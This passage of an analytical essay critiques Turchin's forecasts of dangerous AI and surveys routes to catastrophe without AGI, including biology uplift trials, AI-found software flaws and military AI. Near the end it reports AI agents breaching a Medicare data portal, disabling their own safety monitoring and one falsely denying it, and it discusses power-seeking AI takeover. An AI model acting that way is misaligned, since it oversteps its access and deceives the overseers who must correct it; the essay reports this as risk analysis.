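The date passed three weeks ago, when a little over eight billion people were alive. As Turchin knew, the law had stopped working in the 1960s because people can't reproduce that fast. He suggested that the combined number of humans and computers was still growing very quickly. This looks like changing what is counted so that the curve still fits, since phones don't invent anything. The idea makes more sense for AI that does research, because better AI could then produce still better AI without population growth. METR's estimate may be an early measurement of that feedback, but it covers one company and can't show whether the curve is hyperbolic.

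Turchin's other main example comes from Alexander Panov, who dated the great revolutions in nature and technology and found that each interval was 2.67 times shorter than the one before. Panov's own limit was 2004, give or take 15 years. Turchin extended the series from its last two points, 1830 and 1950. The gap between them is 120 years, so the next revolution comes 45 years after 1950, the one after that 17 years later, and so on. The remaining intervals add up to the last gap divided by 1.67:

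- From 1830 and 1950: 1950 + 120 ÷ 1.67 ≈ 2021.9
- From 1991 and 2012: 2012 + 21 ÷ 1.67 ≈ 2024.6

Turchin preferred the later pair because the Cold War ended near the first date and the neural network boom began near the second. The result depends heavily on which events count as revolutions. If the next one after 1991 was ChatGPT, in 2022, the limit falls around 2040. The series also becomes absurd near its end, because with Turchin's dates the tenth revolution after 2012 would follow the ninth by about ten hours.

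In the 2021 revision, Turchin noted that the series had predicted a revolution in 2020 and that the Covid pandemic began that year, but he saw no other sign that history was speeding up. The series' limit of 2024.6 has since passed. AI has improved enormously, but ordinary life is not changing at anything like an infinite rate.

Korotayev drew a different conclusion from such curves. He found that several of them converge on 2027–2029 and, as Turchin reports, took this to mark the end of the old trends and the start of a global slowdown. This is the better reading of the mathematics. No real quantity reaches infinity, so the limit is only the latest date by which the curve must stop fitting, and the curve can't show what will replace it. Population growth slowed decades before its curve reached the limit. Turchin added that catastrophes might become more likely as the limit approaches and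 prevent history from reaching it, as a falling object is destroyed before it reaches the centre of a black hole. The curve would then be compatible with a takeoff, a slowdown or a disaster, so it would predict very little.

### 2017 as the new 1939

The preprint also contains a shorter historical argument, in a single table row. Turchin calls 2017 "new 1939", a reference to the year the major powers began the race for nuclear weapons, and gives 2022 as the earliest date for powerful AI. He made the full argument only in the 2021 revision. There he matched the discovery of fission in 1938 with the deep learning breakthrough of 2012. He matched the letter that Einstein and others wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939 with 2017, when Vladimir Putin said that whoever creates AI will rule the world and China was seeking global leadership. The first bomb existed six years after the letter, which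 would put military-grade AI in the early 2020s.

The two halves of the analogy don't line up, because 1938 and 1939 are one year apart, while 2012 and 2017 are five years apart. Turchin also used the bombs of 1945 as his milestone, which doesn't fit his own definition of dangerous AI because those bombs couldn't cause a global catastrophe. He wrote that catastrophic nuclear war became a real possibility only after 10–20 years, and he counted 23 years from Einstein's letter to the Cuban missile crisis. Adding 10–20 years to 2017 gives 2027–2037. The analogy still rests on one case, chosen because the project succeeded quickly, but this version's prediction has not yet failed.

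### Waiting for a crucial idea

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had suggested that AI depends less on hardware than on one crucial idea, which would make its arrival unpredictable. Turchin answered that having more researchers makes it more likely that someone will find the idea in any given year. The number of students taking machine learning at major universities had grown about tenfold from 2007 to 2017. The creator of Keras, a popular programming tool, estimated that the number of neural network researchers had grown from 10,000 to a million in about three years.

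In the revision, Turchin calculated that if the field grows tenfold every decade, a century of research at the old pace takes only 10–15 years. Counting from 2012, this gives 2022–2027. The arithmetic is about right if ten times as many researchers have ten times as many useful ideas. Turchin doubted that they do, because nobody can read all the papers or test everything in them. The researchers in the 2023 survey had similar doubts. Grace and colleagues report that, when asked what would have slowed the past decade's progress most, respondents ranked halving the fall in computing costs first and halving researcher effort near the bottom.

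An important idea may also go unrecognised for a while. In a list of recent efficiency gains, Turchin gave one line to a 2017 Google paper on networks that use "attention". That paper introduced the transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and most later language models.

### Gott's formula

The physicist J. Richard Gott proposed estimating how long something will last from its age alone, assuming that we observe it at a random moment in its life. Turchin applied this to AI research, which he dated from 1951, making it 67 years old in 2018. If 2018 is equally likely to fall anywhere between the beginning and the end of that research, there is a 50 percent chance that it falls in the second half, in which case at most 67 years remain. In general, the chance that the research succeeds within F more years is F / (F + 67).

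Turchin calculated only the 50 percent date, 2085. His own argument calls for the early part of the distribution:

- 5 percent: F = 67 × 0.05 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 3.5 years, or about 2021
- 10 percent: F = 67 × 0.10 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 7.4 years, or about 2025

These match the early dates from the 2016 survey almost exactly, but only by coincidence, because the formula uses no information about AI except its starting date. Applied in 1961, it would have given a 50 percent chance of success by 1971. Its 5 percent date also keeps moving. That date is always ahead of the present by about a nineteenth of the time elapsed since 1951, which today puts it around 2030. Because it is always a little way ahead, it can't be used to decide when to start worrying.

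Turchin then divided the remaining 67 years by ten, because the number of researchers had recently grown tenfold, and arrived at about 2025. This step is ad hoc, since it shortens the future to allow for the extra researchers but leaves the past in ordinary years. The 2025 date is also a median, as he divided the 50 percent figure. If he had divided the 5 percent figure, the earliest date would have been about four months away.

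A consistent version would measure both past and future in researcher-years, so the answer would depend on how the field grew. If its size was constant until 2008, rose tenfold by 2018 and then stayed there, the median is around 2028. If it grew tenfold every decade from the start, the median is only one doubling away, in 2021. Turchin called the exercise speculation, and added in the revision that interest in this style of reasoning doubles every five to ten years, so anyone using it is probably near the end of the period. But people could have said the same in 1998, and the interest might end because the subject goes out of fashion.

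### The table that combines everything

Near the end of the preprint, Turchin listed most of his methods in one table, with columns for the earliest date ("first 5 percent"), the median and the date of a catastrophe. Hardware had reached the required level by 2017. The other early dates run from 2021 to 2025, and he concluded that the methods agree.

Fourteen of the table's 24 cells are empty, including the whole rows for training data and future funding, although Turchin had worked out 2021–2022 for training data earlier in the text. Gott's formula has no row. Only three rows have medians, which are 2025, 2030 and 2062. The methods give similar dates for the beginning of the distribution, but their medians differ by up to 37 years.

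Even the agreement about the beginning is doubtful, because only the survey row contains a real 5 percent date. The 2021 and 2022 entries for neural networks are the years in which a trend line crosses the human level, so they are central estimates. Turchin wrote that these forecasts "converge to a median in the coming decade". The 2025 entry for hyperbolic growth is the average of 2021, from Panov's series, and 2030, from a similar series by Jürgen Schmidhuber. Listing these best guesses in the same column as a 5 percent date makes them seem to confirm each other.

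The methods also share much of their evidence. Turchin acknowledged that technological trends influence the experts in surveys. His network forecasts also assume that hardware keeps improving, and the neural network boom of 2012 is both a data point in Panov's series and the counterpart of fission in the nuclear analogy. The boom also attracted the researchers that the crucial-idea argument depends on. If it had stalled, most of the dates would have been wrong together. I would count the table as at most two or three independent pieces of evidence.

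Every date in the "earliest" column has now passed without a catastrophe. How much this counts against Turchin depends on what each date meant. The 2021 and 2022 dates were wrong if they were central estimates of human-level AI, but they were always likely to pass uneventfully if they marked only a 5 percent chance. Turchin left the table out of the 2021 revision and moved the earliest date towards 2025.

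Forecasts with intermediate steps are easier to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario's numbers with events and found that progress was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. Turchin's neural network trends can be checked in a similar way, but his estimate of when the probability of dangerous AI first reaches 5 percent cannot.

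The straight line through the 2016 survey gave about a 12.5 percent chance of dangerous AI by 2027, while Baumann gave less than 1 percent for nearly the same decade. If dangerous AI doesn't arrive in that time, the outcome will favour Baumann's estimate by only about 1.13 to 1, but if it does, the outcome will favour the survey estimate by more than 12 to 1.

Newer forecasts allow a provisional check on earlier estimates. A well-calibrated forecaster who starts at 1 percent will later reach 50 percent at most one time in 50, compared with one time in four for a forecaster who starts at 12.5 percent. If the AI Futures Project is roughly right about 2027, Baumann's figure was probably much too low. But the project's predicted dates are among the earliest, and an AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything might still not cause a catastrophe.

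## Routes to catastrophe that do not need AGI

Most of the forecasts Turchin collected concern AI that matches people at nearly everything, but his definition of dangerous AI also covers more limited systems. He wrote only a few lines in the preprint about how such systems could lead to catastrophe, and referred readers to *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a catalogue he wrote with David Denkenberger. It sorts scenarios by how powerful the AI is and by who or what causes the disaster, and the first group requires only narrow AI.

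### What narrow AI could do

Turchin and Denkenberger argue that a system with superhuman ability in one domain is dangerous if people can come to harm in that domain. Their main example is malicious software that adapts itself to many kinds of machine and writes convincing messages to trick people into installing it. The damage depends on what the software can reach. In 2018 few computers could directly hurt anyone, but Turchin and Denkenberger expected this to change as cars, factories and household devices went online. Industries that had once managed without computers would also stop working if the computers failed, which could leave people without food, heating or medicine. The two left their list of targets incomplete to avoid giving terrorists ideas.

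Turchin feared that someone would use narrow AI to design many dangerous viruses and start several pandemics at once. He also thought cheap drones that pick their own targets might start an arms race with fewer barriers to escalation than the nuclear one. But he thought drones were more likely to destabilise the world than to cause a global catastrophe by themselves.

Nuclear command is a concern because leaders have only minutes to respond to a warning. Computer errors caused many near misses, and quick human intervention prevented war, as when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged an alarm to be false in 1983. An AI that plans strategy might also choose a dangerous way to "win", such as a pre-emptive strike. A nuclear power's secret service might use narrow AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to take over the world. This advantage would be smaller than a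 superintelligence's, so using it might require a war.

Turchin and Denkenberger thought a narrow-AI virus confined to one domain would probably not cause human extinction. Many such viruses at once might, and so might a single virus that could affect almost every computer, especially if its makers designed it to do as much damage as possible. If the threat grew gradually, antivirus companies could prepare and people could switch off the most vulnerable systems, but a sudden breakthrough or a coordinated surprise attack would leave no time for either.

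### When harms weaken the response

In Turchin and Denkenberger's worst case, many attacks arrive together. The philosopher Adam Bales describes a different way for harms from AI to combine in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025). Some harms make society worse at dealing with others, so together they do much more damage than they would separately. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest and weaken governments, while repeated emergencies use up money and staff. Rich people can shield themselves from much of the damage and then have less reason to fix it. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what has gone wrong.

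A society in this condition might let a few people or states take lasting control, or hand more and more decisions to competing AI systems until people could no longer take them back. Bales adds that a power-seeking AI would need less ability to take over such a society than to take over a healthy one. He counts a permanent dictatorship as an existential catastrophe, but Turchin and Denkenberger limit their catalogue to human extinction and the end of civilisation.

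Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to investigate. He sets aside possible benefits, such as AI that improves cyber defence more than it improves attacks. He also concedes in a footnote that a dramatic accident could lead to careful regulation and so reduce other harms. The overall effect depends on whether harms mostly weaken the response or mostly provoke one, which he doesn't estimate.

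### The complexity of omnicide

In the abstract of the LessWrong draft, Turchin wrote that AI becomes dangerous when it can solve the "computational complexity of omnicide" (omnicide means killing everyone). He used the phrase in a section heading of the preprint without explaining it there, and argued the idea in full only in the 2021 revision.

Turchin argued that AI could become able to cause human extinction at a level well below superintelligence, because the difficulty of the task depends on the tools available. Many writers had assumed that only a superintelligence could kill everyone, since it would first have to invent something like advanced nanotechnology. But provoking a nuclear war may be relatively simple, and better equipment for reading and making DNA makes biological weapons easier to develop for any bad actor, human or AI. Causing extinction therefore gets easier while AI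 becomes more capable, and the danger begins when AI's ability catches up with the difficulty of the task. If the difficulty ever falls below human ability, people could destroy themselves without AI, for instance through an accidental nuclear war.

A hypothetical example shows why the second line, the task's difficulty, matters. Suppose AI would have to become 1,000 times better at this task, which is about ten doublings. If its ability doubles every year, the lines cross in ten years. If the difficulty also halves every two years, the gap closes by one and a half doublings a year, and the lines cross in less than seven years.

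Turchin gave no such numbers, and nobody has a unit for either line. The idea explains why danger might come before AGI but can't be used to predict when. The dates in his articles come from trends towards human-level AI. He also assumed the difficulty only falls, although vaccines and better software security would raise it. His definition of dangerous AI sets the threshold at global catastrophe rather than extinction, so AI would meet it sooner.

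Turchin cautioned that the ability to cause a catastrophe is not enough to bring one about. Someone must want to use that ability, or a chain of events must lead to its misuse. Global nuclear war, for example, has been possible for decades without happening. He thought this would no longer be reassuring if powerful AI became widely available, because among enough users somebody will try everything. If a million people each had an independent one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe with AI, the chance that at least one of them would do so in a given year would be 1 − (1 − 10^-6)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent. With a hundred such people, it would be 0.01 percent. Restricting access can therefore greatly reduce the risk even if the AI stays just as capable.

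### Biology

AI now does as well as experts on many biology tests. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Leading models also match or exceed experts on *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of longer tasks that combine biology with software. In a separate demonstration, a model wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA.

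These scores don't show how much AI helps a person who couldn't otherwise do the work. Researchers call this help "uplift" and measure it against what people manage with the internet alone. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts also took, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

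The benefit was much smaller in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI and the internet or the internet alone. Over eight weeks, they attempted tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5.2 percent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the other group, though the AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated the benefit at about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

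Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the result is good evidence against a tenfold benefit but weak evidence against a twofold one. The models ran without their developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, so the classifiers can't explain the result.

One explanation is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire only by working in a laboratory. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found another explanation, that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 are more accurate, so the trial is less reassuring now than when it took place, though only a new trial could show whether better advice leads to more finished work. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that inexperience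 was always a weak safeguard.

Trials with novices may also miss the people AI helps most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that users with some university training in biology may benefit more, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Guerra (2026) points out in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that scientists have already used AI to produce novel viruses.

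Even so, measured gains of two to four times are far below the speed-up of several orders of magnitude in Turchin's 2021 definition, although accuracy and speed are different measures. Among the trials compared in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Claude 3 gave no significant uplift in 2024, while a later trial measured a 2.53-fold improvement with Claude Opus 4.

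### Hacking

AI's progress in hacking has had more visible effects, partly because a hacker can do the whole job on a computer. In April 2026 Anthropic released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because of a leap in its hacking ability, so that they could use it to secure their software. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

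This is a mild case of the sudden breakthrough that Turchin and Denkenberger feared. Anthropic's response gave defenders some of the time they would need, but not much. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

A larger test came in October, when the makers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). Word leaked early, while much of the world was using the vulnerable software. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, as TechTarget recounts in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). This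 was roughly the response Turchin and Denkenberger had hoped for. Five days after the fixes, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) described no mass exploitation.

In this case AI helped defenders find the flaws before criminals did. But criminals can run the same kind of audit and exploit the flaws they find before every website has installed a fix.

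### Military use

The public evidence on military AI is thinner and consists largely of government statements. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, and China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026).

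Human control is a sensible answer to the nuclear scenario, since that is what Petrov provided. It helps less if the human has only a few minutes to decide and sees only what an AI has selected. In the 2021 revision, Turchin expected an arms race to push AI into making decisions too fast and complex for it to explain. Maas (2023) notes that AI might contribute to a global catastrophe even in supporting roles such as intelligence-gathering or logistics. A promise to keep military decisions under human control might not cover those roles.

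### Independent agents and self-improvement

Turchin's other two types of dangerous AI have also begun to appear in weak forms. One was an AI that acts independently in the world, and companies now sell agents that do this for hours at a time. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*, 2026). One of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The planned crackdown is the kind of corrective reaction that Bales mentions in his footnote. In two other cases, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and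 one falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). These agents are much less capable than the one Turchin described, but they show that AI can act outside its instructions well before it reaches that level.

The other was AI that improves itself. In the revision, he expected this to begin inside "self-improving organisations", companies whose software helps their staff design better software, with people still involved at many steps. This fairly describes how AI companies work in 2026, and METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up suggests that the effect is already large. Tests of AI research ability support this, but most are out of date. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that the best score on a set of machine-learning competitions rose from 17 percent in October 2024 to 64 percent in February 2026.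 Agents from 2024 and 2025 beat human experts at AI research tasks when time was short but lost to them when there was plenty. Another study in the survey found untested claims in about half of the agents' reasoning. None of this is AI that improves itself without people, which Turchin expected closer to 2030.

### General-purpose models instead of narrow ones

Turchin made an important mistake about which kind of AI would open these routes. Much of the new ability in both biology and hacking came from general-purpose models. The laboratory trial and the PHP audits used models from companies whose products people also use for essays and homework. Turchin and Denkenberger had imagined a virus with some built-in intelligence, or a narrow system for designing pathogens. As late as 2021, Turchin thought a narrow AI for biology might be among the first dangerous systems, arriving in about five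 years.

Narrow AI systems are still a source of risk. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) (roughly, "The day AI gives birth to bioweapons") recalls that a drug-discovery AI, used in reverse, generated 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes general-purpose agents that can increasingly run specialised biology tools by themselves. This lets more people use the tools without having to master them, and lets experts test far more designs.

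The change makes the danger harder to foresee, because a developer who is only trying to make a model better at workplace tasks can also make it better at hacking or biology. It also makes some protections easier, because a company that runs a general-purpose model on its own servers can monitor its use, refuse requests or limit access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Nobody can do this with a program that a user has already downloaded. But these safeguards are imperfect. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting information with possible dangerous uses.

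### Why no catastrophe has followed

None of these routes has led to a global catastrophe in the eight years since the classification appeared. This rules out very high estimates of the risk but not moderate ones. At a constant risk of 20 percent a year, the chance of eight years without a catastrophe would be about 17 percent, while at 1 percent a year it would be 92 percent. Those years also provide little evidence about the models of late 2026, which have existed for only a few weeks or months.

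The practical barriers are a better argument. A catastrophe requires materials, working equipment, many steps that all succeed, and somebody who wants it to happen. Even the most automated laboratories depend on people. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a Chinese laboratory in which AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments. People built it, kept it stocked and repaired some of its failures, and its demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, with no living cells. MIT Technology Review reports that quite a few scientists consider current biosecurity measures sufficient.

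They may be right about the present, since the best laboratory evidence shows little benefit to novices. But that evidence comes from models more than a year old, and a laboratory that runs on plain-language requests is the kind of tool Turchin expected to make the task easier. Guerra wants governments to build several layers of defence before anyone demonstrates that AI-enabled bioweapons work. In Turchin's terms, this would raise the difficulty of the task while AI's ability is still catching up.
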